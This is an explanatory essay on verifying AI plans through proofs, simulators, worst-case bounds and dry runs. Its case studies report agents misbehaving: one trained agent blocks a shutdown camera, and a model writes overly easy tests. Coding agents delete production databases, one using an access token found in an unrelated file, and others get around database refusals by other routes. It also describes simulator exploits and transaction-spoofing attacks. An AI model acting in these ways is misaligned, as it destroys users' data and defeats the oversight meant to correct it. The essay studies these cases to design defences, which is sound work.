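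The most general certificates are the written proofs that mathematicians use. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write proofs in enough detail for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed rules. The kernel can check proofs that it could never find. In 2026, AI laboratories published mathematical results with proofs checked in Lean. A mathematician can accept such a proof without trusting the AI or understanding the argument.

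The mathematician still has to read the statement that the AI proved. Suppose the town wants a proof that its schedule is safe for every day on which demand is between 3,000 and 5,000 cubic metres, but someone types the limits the wrong way round. The formal statement then covers days on which demand is both above 5,000 and below 3,000. No such days exist, so the statement is true of any schedule, and Lean will accept a proof of it even if the town's schedule is unsafe.

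A typing error in a requirement is easy to fix once someone sees it, but the problem is harder when people can't express what they want. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, gives the example of an AI that hands a shopper a mathematical proof that one fridge is the best choice by the shopper's own long-term values. The shopper can't check the proof because it relies on assumptions about those values, and the shopper doesn't know them well enough to judge those assumptions. According to the comment, even for ordinary software, stating formally what a program should do can be as much work as writing it. Certificates therefore work best where the requirement is much simpler than the plan, as with "the tank must not overflow" but not "the town must be better off".

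### Checking a language model's plans with external verifiers

Valmeekam, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can’t Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, propose a similar division of labour for everyday planning. A language model suggests candidate plans, and external programs check them against an explicit model of the task. Any guarantee comes from these programs. The language model can also help write the task model, but people correct it before the programs use it.

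The proposal grew out of experiments in which language models were bad at checking their own work. In one, GPT-4 had to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. A few lines of code can check a colouring by looking at each connection in turn. GPT-4 was bad at finding colourings and no better at checking them. Letting it criticise and revise its own answers made the results worse, because it sometimes rejected a correct colouring and replaced it with a wrong one.

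Valmeekam and colleagues also found that only about 12% of GPT-4's plans on a set of standard planning problems ran without errors and reached the goal. Later models are much more capable, so the paper's claim that language models can't plan is a weak reason to use external verifiers today. A better reason is that a sound verifier gives the same guarantee for a strong planner as for a weak one. Building one takes work, though. Valmeekam and colleagues note that a simulator could replace the verifier, "but someone has to write that simulator too".

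### Is checking easier than finding?

Certificates suggest that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one, and much of the hope of using powerful AI safely depends on whether this is true. If people can check work they couldn't have done themselves, they can delegate it to an AI they don't fully trust. Wentworth thinks checking often isn't easier. He attributes the opposite view to Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, and considers this difference the main source of their disagreements about AI.

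In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, Wentworth traces the common intuition that checking a solution is easier than finding one to the question of whether P equals NP. NP is, roughly, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are hard to solve. But because NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, this doesn't show that checking is easier in general. For other problems, checking can be harder than finding. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide for every possible program whether it stops.

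Several commenters objected that this example leaves out the evidence. If the programmer has to supply a proof that the program stops, the checker can read the proof, and can send the program back if the proof is too hard to follow. Another commenter made a similar point with prime numbers. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but it is very hard to check that the product has exactly two prime factors if you see only the product. The check becomes easy if the person who made the number also supplies the primes.

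The longest exchange is about how much a checker has to catch. The main reply to Wentworth is that delegation mostly needs everyday checks. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it. A response on Wentworth's side is that reviewing is easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would agree to review a paper if missing an error carried a death sentence. The reply is that nobody would agree to write a paper under that penalty either, and that a fair chance of catching a problem is enough for delegation.

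Which side is right depends on the stakes. A fair chance of catching each bad schedule may be enough for a town that can fix its mistakes and replace a dishonest contractor, but it isn't enough to prevent a harm that must never happen, because the planner can keep trying until one gets through.

The main reply also suggests using other AI systems as critics. Proving that a program has no security flaws is very hard, but people can usually confirm a flaw quickly once a critic points it out. But as another commenter objected, finding and fixing flaws one at a time doesn't tell anyone when the last one is gone, and the town needs to know that before it runs the schedule.

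Even with a perfect simulator, a plan can be hard to check because there are so many possible outcomes to simulate. The rules of chess are a perfect simulator because they are exact, cover everything that can change the board, and describe every move the players can make. A child who knows the rules can check whether a grandmaster's move is legal. To check whether it is safe, the child would have to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on. Simulating one game in which the move turns out well gives little evidence about the others.

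A certificate can help here too, if the checkmate is only a few moves away. Suppose White claims to have a forced checkmate in three moves, and Black has 30 legal replies each time. White's certificate lists one answer to each reply, which leads to 30 × 30 = 900 final positions, and a program that knows only the rules can check them all. Without the certificate, and with 30 legal moves for White as well, the program might have to search 30⁵, or about 24 million, sequences of moves. But for a forced checkmate in ten moves, the certificate itself would have up to 30⁹, or about 20 trillion, final positions. Nobody could check it without an argument that covers many positions at once.

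The tank has such an argument. The inflow may vary from minute to minute, so there are very many possible futures, but the highest level always comes from the highest inflow. If the tank doesn't overflow at 10 cubic metres a minute, it doesn't overflow at 3 or at any mixture of lower rates, so a single run covers every case. An exact simulator is most useful when engineers can identify the worst case in advance. Where they can't, or where the model is only approximate, they need to compute bounds on what might happen.

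### Exact models that are not closed

The tank, the proof checker and the chess rules can all be exact because they cover a small or artificial domain. Such a simulator most often misleads people when the real domain turns out to be larger, and something the simulator leaves out affects the variables it simulates. Its predictions about those variables would otherwise be right.

Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) study this problem in a simulated kitchen in *SIMMER*. In their example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, and then chops salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Each step is possible, but bacteria from the chicken end up in the salad. Lu and colleagues call this a *latent failure*, an error that doesn't block any step and shows its effects only later. An *immediate failure* stops the plan at once, as when the robot tries to chop lettuce that is still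 in the fridge.

Many simulated households used to test AI planners would approve the salad plan because, according to Lu and colleagues, they track things like where objects are and whether a door is open, but not contamination. Adding a variable for whether food is clean wouldn't be enough. If washing were the only action that changed this variable, washed lettuce would stay clean in the simulation whatever board the robot used. The simulator would be correct about washing but still get the salad wrong, because the model would not be closed.

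SIMMER closes more of these gaps. It covers 77 actions and 262 objects, drawn from online recipes, and models contamination spreading between objects on contact. A program runs each plan step by step and records any impossible step. At the end it checks the kitchen for problems that did not make any step impossible, such as contaminated food on the table or a stove left on.

Six language models each wrote plans for 100 cooking tasks. At most 17% of any model's plans were free of errors, and between 29% and 56% contained a latent failure, depending on the model. Failures that no later step could repair, such as contaminated salad, occurred in 20% to 45% of plans. These figures cover only the hazards that the developers wrote into SIMMER, so a plan that passes may still go wrong in a real kitchen.

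In the test most relevant to previews, GPT-5.4 planned one step at a time and saw the updated state of the kitchen after each step. Compared with writing the whole plan at once, this reduced immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.06 per plan but increased latent failures from 1.11 to 1.98. The feedback did not reveal latent failures, and Lu and colleagues think that the extra steps GPT-5.4 took to correct its visible mistakes created more chances for them. The share of plans with no errors fell from 13% to 10%, although counting only impossible steps would have made the planner look almost perfect.

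GPT-5.4 could identify many of these hazards but usually didn't check for contamination unless asked. When the researchers asked it to predict each action's effects and check for dangers before writing the action down, latent failures fell to 0.34 per plan. Asking it only to track the state of the kitchen cut immediate failures by 61% but left latent failures at 1.13 per plan.

Engineers can sometimes discover that a model isn't closed by comparing its predictions with measurements. If the neighbouring town opened its emergency pipe, the tank would fill faster than 10 cubic metres a minute, and the town could close its own valve as soon as the level meter showed this. That would limit the damage, though it might not prevent an overflow. In the kitchen, this comparison would reveal no error, because the robot's camera shows clean lettuce on a dry board, as the simple simulator predicted.

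## Physics-based simulators and worst-case bounds

The simple kitchen simulator was wrong about the salad because it left out the route that bacteria took to the lettuce. A simulator of a water tank is less likely to make this kind of error. Water is conserved, so the volume in the tank changes only by what flows in and out. An engineer may still leave a pipe out of the model, but the level meter's readings will then differ from the model's predictions.

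### What the conservation laws settle

Conservation of mass holds for every schedule the town's AI could write, however capable the AI is, including kinds of schedule no operator has tried. A simulator that learned from past schedules doesn't guarantee accurate predictions for new ones. An AI that knows more hydraulics than the town's engineers may find a better way to fill the tank, but it can't add more water to the tank than flows in.

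Physics also sets a minimum on the energy a pumping schedule needs. Lifting one cubic metre of water by 50 metres takes at least 0.136 kilowatt-hours, however efficient the pumps are. If a schedule lifts 3,000 cubic metres from a river to a tank 50 metres above it, the pumps need at least 409 kilowatt-hours. A forecast of 300 kilowatt-hours must therefore be wrong, and the utility can reject it without knowing how the AI arrived at it.

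These checks rule out some outcomes but don't identify which of the remaining ones is correct. For example, reversing the flow through the old main conserves mass and energy but still turns the tap water brown.

### What a hydraulic solver needs besides the laws

A simulator needs much more than conservation laws to predict a particular pressure at a particular hour. For each hour, EPANET calculates the pressure at every junction and the flow in every pipe from two sets of equations. The first set makes the water entering each junction equal the water leaving it plus whatever customers draw there, and the second relates the flow in each pipe to the pressure lost along it. According to EPA's *Analysis Algorithms*, the program starts with an estimate of the flows that may not conserve water, then improves it in rounds, each solving a simplified version of the equations. The final answer therefore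 conserves water only to within a tolerance. If the program reaches its maximum number of rounds before meeting that tolerance, a setting determines whether it stops or continues with flows that don't balance. A preview should reject any schedule for which this happens.

The equations also need parameters. In EPANET's default formula, each pipe has a smoothness number C, and the pressure lost in the pipe is proportional to C to the power −1.852. If the town's records give a C of 100 but corrosion has lowered it to 80, the real loss is 1.51 times the predicted one. A pipe that should lose 14 psi then loses about 21, so a street with a predicted pressure of 24 psi gets about 17, which is below the town's minimum of 20. The predicted pressure is wrong even though the simulator conserves water exactly.

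The simulator also depends on boundary conditions, the values it takes from outside. *EPANET*, a third-party help page from tbn2net, explains that the user prescribes time patterns for customers' demand, while the EPANET program computes tank levels from the flows. The program can't predict that people will fill their bathtubs when they hear that the town plans to lower the pressure tonight. Version 2.2 can make demand depend on pressure, which EPA lists among the notable improvements, but that option models the physical effect that a tap delivers less at low pressure, not people's decisions to hoard water.

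The program also approximates tank levels. It typically moves forward an hour at a time and updates each tank as if the flow it has just computed stays constant for the whole hour. If the inflow starts at 100 cubic metres an hour and falls to 90 as the tank fills and the back pressure rises, a one-hour step adds 100 cubic metres where the real tank gains about 95. Shorter steps reduce the error.

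The program's tank limits could mislead a preview more badly. According to EPANET's *The Network Model*, the simulator stops the inflow when a tank reaches its maximum level and the outflow when it reaches its minimum. A harm test that checks for a simulated level above the maximum will therefore never find one, even if the schedule keeps filling a full tank. In the real town, the inflow stops only if the shut-off valve works. Version 2.2 has an option that lets full tanks overflow, so the town should switch it on or have the test flag any tank that reaches its maximum.

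Other systems are *chaotic*, meaning that small errors grow exponentially, so better parameters and shorter steps don't help for long. If an error doubles every hour, one millimetre becomes about a kilometre after 20 hours, and measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely delays this by only ten hours. Weather is chaotic over days. In a town's water network, by contrast, errors in tank levels fade whenever the operators refill the tanks, but the heatwave that drives up demand is as hard to predict as any other weather.

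### Agents that exploited physics engines

A search can exploit the approximations in a physics engine, a program that simulates moving bodies. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures, describes a 1990s experiment in which Karl Sims tried to evolve swimming creatures. Some evolved to twitch small body parts very fast, which propelled them through the simulated water at impossible speeds.

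The fault was in the arithmetic. The engine used the Euler method, which assumes that a body's speed and the forces on it stay constant during each short step, then updates both and repeats. Take a limb that swings back and forth like a weight on a spring. If h is the length of a step and ω measures how fast the limb swings, each step multiplies the limb's energy by

1 + (ωh)².

A real limb on a frictionless spring would keep the same energy. With ωh = 0.01, the simulated limb gains 0.01% per step, too little to notice. If it twitches ten times as fast, it gains 1% per step, and after 100 steps it has 2.7 times the energy it started with. The faster the twitch, the more energy the creature gains from the simulator's error, so selecting for the fastest swimmers was enough to evolve creatures that exploited it.

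EPANET's hourly tank update uses the same method, but its errors stay small because the rising water level in a filling tank reduces further inflow. An AI that searched thousands of schedules for low cost could still learn to fill the tanks in the hours when the update overstates the inflow. With little computation, a separate program can guard against such errors in both simulators by adding up the energy or water at the start and end of each run and rejecting the plan if the totals don't match. This check should have caught Sims's swimmers, whose muscles had not done enough work to explain their speed.

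A planner can also defeat the check by breaking the simulator. In another anecdote from the collection, programs played noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, and one evolved to place its mark extremely far away. Its opponents tried to expand their model of the board to include the move, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited. A preview that treats "no result" as "no harm found" could be beaten in the same way.

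### Do learned simulators obey physical laws?

A learned simulator has no built-in conservation laws unless its designers add them. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) tested whether video-generating networks learn such laws from examples. They trained networks on videos of simulated balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell, then gave them the first few frames of new videos and compared the predicted motion with the correct one. For motions within the range of the training videos, the predictions were almost perfect. Outside that range, the errors were about ten times larger, and bigger networks and more videos didn't fix them. When the training set contained only slow and fast balls, a ball of medium speed tended to slow down or speed up in the predicted video until it resembled one of the training examples.

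Tests with real footage gave similar results. Motamed, Culp and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generative Video Models Understand Physical Principles?*, filmed 66 physical events, such as objects falling or liquids spreading, and asked video models to continue each clip. On a scale where a second filmed take of the same event counts as 100, the best model scored about 30. How realistic a model's videos looked was only weakly related to its score. Newer models have scored higher, but the failure described in both studies matters for previews because a capable planner's best ideas tend to lie outside the simulator's training data, where a learned simulator may replace them with something more familiar without anyone noticing.

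Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds a criticism that would apply even to an accurate learned model. The model usually doesn't include the assumptions behind a prediction, its range of error or the conditions in which it stops holding, so nobody can check them when deciding whether to trust a result. Zou's example is a self-driving car that engineers have validated for certain visibility and sensor quality. On the road, something has to detect when fog has taken the car outside those conditions and work out what that means for safety.

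### Computing a worst-case bound

If a simulator's inputs are uncertain, the town can enter ranges instead of single values and compute the range of possible results. A *worst-case bound* is a range guaranteed to contain the true outcome, though it may be much wider than necessary. In formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of systems, a model that produces such ranges is a *sound over-approximation*. It includes everything that can happen and some things that can't.

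Take a tank that holds 500 cubic metres at the start. The inflow is between 95 and 105 cubic metres an hour, and customers draw between 80 and 120. The level must stay between 300 and 700. In the worst hour for running dry, 95 flows in and 120 flows out, so the tank loses 25. In the worst hour for overfilling, 105 flows in and 80 flows out, so it gains 25. After t hours the level must therefore lie between 500 − 25t and 500 + 25t:

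| Hours | Lowest possible level | Highest possible level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 425 | 575 | Approve |
| 6 | 350 | 650 | Approve |
| 8 | 300 | 700 | Exactly at the limits |
| 12 | 200 | 800 | Refuse |

The preview approves the six-hour plan without a demand forecast, even though the AI may have an excellent one based on the weather and the football calendar, because no course of demand within the range can take the level outside the limits. As long as the real inflow and demand stay within their ranges, no six-hour plan that breaks a level limit can pass, even if the planner is hostile or tends to make the same mistakes as the simulator.

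The 12-hour plan fails the same test, though it may be safe. If demand and inflow varied evenly within their ranges and independently from hour to hour, the chance of falling below 300 would be less than one in a million, because high and low hours would mostly cancel out. The bound does not rely on independence, and this caution is justified because tanks tend to run dry on hot days, when demand is near the top of its range every hour.

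The town can tighten the bound if it knows more. Suppose its meter records justify a range of 80 to 95 for the first six hours, at night, and 105 to 120 for the next six, during the day. Then the level can't fall at night or rise during the day, and it changes by at most 150 in each period. It stays between 350 and 650 for all 12 hours, so the preview can approve the plan.

Conservation laws help here too. Suppose a pipe carries between 0 and 40 cubic metres of water an hour from one tank to another. A simulator that bounds each tank separately would calculate that, in an hour, the first loses 0 to 40 and the second gains 0 to 40, so their total could rise or fall by up to 40. But the pipe can't change the total. A simulator that also tracks the total avoids rejecting plans because of gains or losses that the pipe can't cause.

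The biggest gain comes from replacing the fixed list of settings with a rule that responds to the level. For example, the pumps could deliver 120 to 130 cubic metres an hour whenever an hourly reading is below 500, and 70 to 80 otherwise. The level then rises by 0 to 50 in the next hour if it was below 500, and falls by 0 to 50 if it was 500 or above. A tank that starts at 500 therefore stays between 450 and 550, even with the same uncertain demand that made the 12-hour list unacceptable. The range of possible levels grows when the settings don't respond to readings, so a simulator too crude to approve a day-long list may be good enough to approve such a rule.

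### What refusal costs

With worst-case bounds, a simulator built on limited knowledge produces wide ranges, so it rejects plans instead of passing them by mistake. The town then loses useful plans rather than suffering harm.

The savings lost to loose bounds depend on which schedules the bounds reject. Suppose the AI drafts 9,000 harmless schedules and only 2,000 of them pass. If savings follow a bell curve and are unrelated to whether a schedule is rejected, the best remaining schedule saves about 3.4 standard deviations more than the average, compared with 3.8 for the best of all 9,000. Rejecting more than three quarters of the schedules would then lose about a tenth of the gain over an average schedule. But cheap schedules tend to run tanks low and pressures close to the limit, where loose bounds reject the most schedules, so the real loss is probably higher.

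Refusing is also not always safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, discuss automatic emergency braking, which needs only a simple sensor, such as radar, and a model of how the car moves. They think engineers can give strong assurance for such a system within a narrow domain, for example forward collisions on highways below 80 miles an hour. But it sometimes brakes when there is no danger or brakes harder than necessary, and a sudden stop can cause a collision from behind. For the town, refusing a schedule means running another one. If the only alternative on the hottest day of the year is yesterday's list, refusing may be more dangerous, so the fallback needs to be checked too.

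Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a layer in between. A self-driving car might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The emergency brake, which detects only an obstruction, would stop the car hard at the last moment. A third system, with its own simpler learned model, could change lanes earlier just in case. Nobody can prove that this third system is right, but it only has to make emergency stops rare, not guarantee safety.

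A simulator that refuses unfamiliar cases can even guard against a variable it lacks. In 2020, two papers built this kind of refusal into reinforcement learning for agents that learn only from recorded data. *MOReL*, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, compared several simulators and ended a simulated run with a large penalty when their predictions differed by more than a threshold. *MOPO*, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, subtracted a penalty from the agent's score at each step in proportion to the model's estimated error. Yu, Thomas and colleagues proved that the resulting policy's real-world score is at least any other policy's real-world score minus twice that other policy's expected penalty. The agent therefore gives up little compared with policies that stay on familiar ground, but it may miss an excellent policy that leaves it. The proof requires that the estimated error never be smaller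 than the true error, which the method can't ensure in practice.

For the town, a rule of this kind might reject any schedule that sends water through a main in a direction or at a speed not found in last year's records. The rule would prevent the reversed flow in the old main without a variable for sediment, and without anyone knowing why the reversal was a problem. It would also reject every harmless schedule that is new in the same way.

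### Plans that the overseer can't follow

A check can also limit an agent earlier, while it is learning which plans pay off. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for whatever good results follow later, even if no person understands why it helped. An agent can therefore learn a long plan that games its score, with each step looking harmless. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, changed what the agent gets credit for. Ordinary training rewards the action at step t for

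rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number slightly below 1, discounts later ones. MONA rewards the action for rₜ plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later on. The actual later rewards never count towards it.

In one experiment, an agent in a simple grid world earned a reward for every box it pushed into a hole. Its designers wanted it to deliver only one, and a camera was meant to shut it down after the first. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera with a box and then deliver more. With MONA, it delivered one box, because blocking the camera led to rewards only several steps later and the overseer saw no merit in doing so. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned its reward when the program passed those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write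 tests that were too easy. MONA largely prevented this without requiring the overseer to recognise the trick.

The overseer acts as the weak simulator here, and its foresight determines which plans are worth learning. This has the same drawback as refusal. If the town's AI wanted to run a tank low at midnight and refill it with cheap electricity at five, an operator who didn't see the reason would rate the action poorly, and the AI would never learn a good plan. A better simulator would help the operator recognize some of these plans as good. But the operator must not start approving odd actions because they turned out well last month, since that would let later results influence the training.

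MONA also doesn't protect against harmful actions that earn immediate reward or look good to the overseer. A language model may have learned from its training text to make long plans. MONA doesn't remove that ability, but it avoids rewarding the model for using it in ways that nobody can follow.

### Can anyone bound the open world?

The town's bounds work because a tank is simple. Dalrymple and colleagues called for world models in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, and the main dispute about those models is whether the approach can cover harder settings. Nora Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, has defended the idea by arguing that a world model has to be sound but doesn't have to be exact. A claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be true even if nobody knows the exact temperature. In her boldest example, she argues that nobody has to simulate a human body to guarantee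 that a virus can't infect people. It would be enough to check every protein of the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. She accepts that such a test would also rule out some useful gene therapies.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the paper, doesn't believe that bounds for interesting settings can be both sound and tight enough to be useful. He objects that advocates cite closed, well-understood domains to show that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of general AI systems to show that it is important. He also thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor systems after deployment, as advocates recommend. He considers the proposal empty until someone demonstrates a working project. Another critic, who broadly agreed with him, asked how anyone could build a sound over-approximation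 of human psychology, given that the approach is meant for AI systems capable of manipulating people.

Ammann concedes that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots or anything else that depends on what a particular person does. She considers it best for domains with solid science and no dominant chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains. This avoids the worry about psychology by excluding it, so someone still has to stop an AI from persuading an operator to switch off the check.

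The disagreement looks smaller when applied to the tank. A sound bound on people's behaviour does exist, because the pipes can deliver only so much water. Suppose that with every tap in town open, customers could draw 400 cubic metres an hour. The tank could then go from 500 to below 300 in about 39 minutes, so the preview could not approve any plan longer than that. The six-hour approval depended on demand staying between 80 and 120. That range is an empirical claim based on records of how people have behaved, and a false rumour about contaminated water could push demand outside it in an afternoon.

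Hatfield-Dodds is right that the result is not an unconditional guarantee. But his point about monitoring seems wrong to the extent that the guarantee has the form "if demand stays in this range, the tank stays within its limits". A meter can measure demand, and if it passes 120, the town can switch to a backup schedule while there is still water in the tank. In the town, the critics' objection applies to how often demand will leave the range. For an AI that writes messages to people, the range of possible reactions has no useful limit, and a sound preview could approve only plans that are safe however people respond.

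### ARIA's programme in late 2026

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was the largest planned test of whether this can work in practice. Its original design included a strand for physical and operational systems. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), nine teams across the UK worked on it. One of them, at Oxford, aimed to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and home batteries on Britain's power grid, using learning agents that grid operators had not yet adopted because nobody could guarantee their safety.

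ARIA has since dropped the planned second phase of that strand. The first-phase projects run to their scheduled end, and ARIA said it was considering extending a few of them. ARIA says rapid advances in AI disproved the hypothesis that developers might hold back from openly releasing high-risk AI with both civilian and military uses. Showing a safer way to deploy powerful AI matters less if the unsafe way is already available. In the 2025 interview with ARIA, Dalrymple said that feedback comes much faster in information technology than in physical systems, and named a formally verified firewall as his leading idea for a first demonstration.

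The £59 million programme now starts with cybersecurity. Teams can apply at any time for funding to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA has them work in eight-week sprints, with a separate team attacking each verified system. Guarantees are easier to give for software than for water or weather, because software's rules are written down. In an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, a small, formally verified operating-system core called seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

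The work on bounds continues in the programme's theory strand. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the strand's ultimate goal as a language in which people and AI systems can "soundly over approximate a wide range of application domains". The language has to express both probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on, such as the range of 80 to 120 for demand. Some theory teams have finished and others are still working. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will invite another round of applications before then. The programme's list of candidates includes water and wastewater operations.

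## Tests for specific dangerous effects

Ammann's proposed guarantee about a virus would cover only whether the virus can infect people. A preview can be just as narrow. It can check whether a plan produces one of a few named effects, such as deleted records, money leaving an account or pressure above a limit, without judging whether the plan is good. The simulator then only has to predict a single variable correctly, which is sometimes possible even when the planner is far more capable.

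### Building a test for one effect

Suppose the town's AI also tidies the utility's customer database, which holds 50,000 records. Every evening it merges duplicates, corrects addresses and removes closed accounts. The utility wants to prevent the loss of customer records, and it can build a test in four steps:

1. Choose an effect precise enough that people can agree whether it happened. "Damage to the database" is too vague, but "a customer's record is missing or changed" will do.
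2. Find a variable that every route to the effect must change. The number of records seems the obvious choice, but an AI that overwrites every address with a blank leaves that number at 50,000. A better variable is the number of original records that no longer exist in their original form. Deleting, overwriting and removing a whole table all raise it.
3. Set a threshold. If an ordinary evening's work changes 30 to 80 records, the utility might refer anything above 100 to a person.
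4. Measure the errors. To count false alarms, the utility can run the test on past evenings. To count false passes it needs examples of damage, and if it has few, it can cause some on a copy. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, did this before a large experiment with AI agents. They injected known damage into every type of database they used and required their scoring program to detect it.

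Such a test still works on a cleverer planner's plans because it checks a condition the effect requires. If the effect can't happen unless a variable rises above a threshold, then a plan that keeps the variable at or below the threshold doesn't cause the effect, whoever wrote the plan. The AI may know a hundred ways to lose 500 records where the utility's engineers know five, but each of them adds 500 to the count of lost records.

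A test of how a plan looks has only a statistical basis. It flags features that past harmful plans had, such as certain words in a command. If 95% of those plans had the feature, a planner's search tends to find more plans like the other 5%.

The logical argument still works only if the preview computes V correctly. Excess pressure can't burst a main unless the pressure in that main rises, so pressure is the right variable for that harm. But EPANET computes steady flows and leaves out the brief pressure surge when a valve slams shut. A schedule could therefore burst a main whose pressure never passes 100 psi in the preview.

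### Dry runs

A dry run works out what a change would do without making it. Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and databases from a written description, compares the description with its record of what already exists and prints a summary. In an example from HashiCorp, Terraform's maker, the summary is "4 to add, 0 to change, 0 to destroy". A test for destructive effects needs only the last number. If it is above zero, a person has to review the plan, however sensible the rest of it appears.

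Kaya and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which a coding agent ran Terraform's destroy command with an out-of-date record while moving the infrastructure of DataTalks.Club. The command deleted the production database and the automatic snapshots, and the data came back a day later only because Amazon's support staff had another snapshot. Such a rule would have referred the command to a person, provided the agent couldn't skip the check.

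Terraform's summary covers only changes made through Terraform, though. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database. The deletion went through the hosting provider's own interface, so a test on Terraform's count would not have detected it.

For databases, the utility can do a dry run by running the AI's commands inside a *transaction*, a group of commands that takes effect together or not at all, then counting the changed records and cancelling everything. Kaya and colleagues tested this cancellation on four database systems. On PostgreSQL and SQLite, cancelling restored a table that the transaction had dropped (deleted whole). MySQL and MariaDB make all changes permanent just before they drop a table, so cancelling did nothing and the table stayed deleted. On those two systems, a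 dry run of commands that drop a table would actually delete it, so the utility should do the dry run on a copy of the database.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends dry runs to any typed command. Its system, CAPER, takes a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, switches off the network and runs the command for real. A language model then reads the user's request and a short report of what the command did, such as changing files, reading stored passwords or attempting connections. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the changes; otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

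The main test used 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool, and the tool also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. An approver that reads only the conversation can't tell the twins apart:

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | – |
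| Language model reading the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, predicting the effects first | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with the observed effects (CAPER) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is only four tasks, so predicting the effects prevented harm about as well as observing them, but only observation cleared the harmless commands. On SABER, a separate set of 682 tasks, CAPER allowed harm in 6.7%, compared with 14.8% for the best of the six rival systems and 19.7% with no approval.

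CAPER uses a language model to decide whether the observed effects fit the request, so it is not a pure effect test. When Wu and colleagues replaced that model with a weaker one, the report of effects still reduced false alarms, from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. A weak model can misjudge good evidence, a risk avoided by tests that only compare a number with a threshold.

### Tests by wording and resemblance

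Rules about the wording of a command are easier to write than tests of its effects. The system *Soteria* (2026) checks agents' plans against formal rules. One rule forbids any query containing "DROP TABLE", and another requires every DELETE to include a WHERE clause, which selects the records to delete. A DELETE with the clause "WHERE 1 = 1", which is true of every record, satisfies the second rule but still empties the table.

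Another of its rules requires a price above zero whenever an agent creates a product. The rule checks a value, so an agent can't evade it by rewording the command. But none of the five e-commerce rules limits prices in updates, so an agent could create a product at a price of 5 and then change the price to −5.

Agents find other routes around a check even when they aren't trying to evade it. Kaya and colleagues asked small language models to free disk space, using an account that couldn't drop or empty tables in one command. After a refusal, the agent went on to delete rows from the same table by some other means in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

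Screening DNA orders is also a test by resemblance, but the stakes are much higher. Many companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with a database and flag it if the closest match is a known hazard. This works well on known hazards. When the US standards institute NIST sent test sequences to screening tool developers without revealing which were hazardous, every tool flagged more than 95% of the hazards, according to *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that AI-redesigned sequences had passed some screening tools until developers updated the tools, according to Eric Horvitz's summary, *The Paraphrase Project*.

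The two results are compatible, because a detection rate for known hazards doesn't carry over to designs that nobody has seen. Updating the tools helps with the designs that prompted the update, but the test still measures resemblance to known hazards. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues for screening by function instead, which would bring the test closer to the effect itself. It notes that the present method also flags some harmless sequences because they come from regulated organisms. However, predicting what a sequence does is far harder than counting deleted records, so for now function is the right variable to test but is hard to compute.

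### Between the preview and the execution

An effect test can use the right variable, compute it correctly and still fail, because the world may change before the plan runs. Cryptocurrency wallets are an example. Before a user signs a transaction, many wallets simulate it and display how the user's balance would change. The simulation checks for the effect that matters, money leaving the account, and runs the actual code of the *contract*, the blockchain program that moves the money.

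Scam Sniffer's *Transaction Simulation Spoofing* describes how thieves got around this. A fraudulent site invited the victim to claim a tiny sum in ether, which the simulation correctly showed. The site then changed the data that the contract relied on. The victim signed about 30 seconds later and lost 143.45 ether, worth about $461,000. Scam Sniffer sells protection against such thefts, so it has a reason to stress the danger, but *WalletProbe* (2025) also found that all ten wallet extensions with a simulator were exposed to a related attack. They simulate one transaction alone, but another may run just before it.

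A contract can also detect that it is running in a simulator and behave harmlessly until the real execution. MetaMask's *What are transaction simulations?* calls this a "red pill" attack and describes a remedy for both tricks. The wallet turns the previewed result into a condition that the blockchain checks during the real transaction. If the actual result doesn't match, the whole transaction reverts, so the thief gains nothing and the user loses only the network fee, which is somewhat higher because of the extra check.

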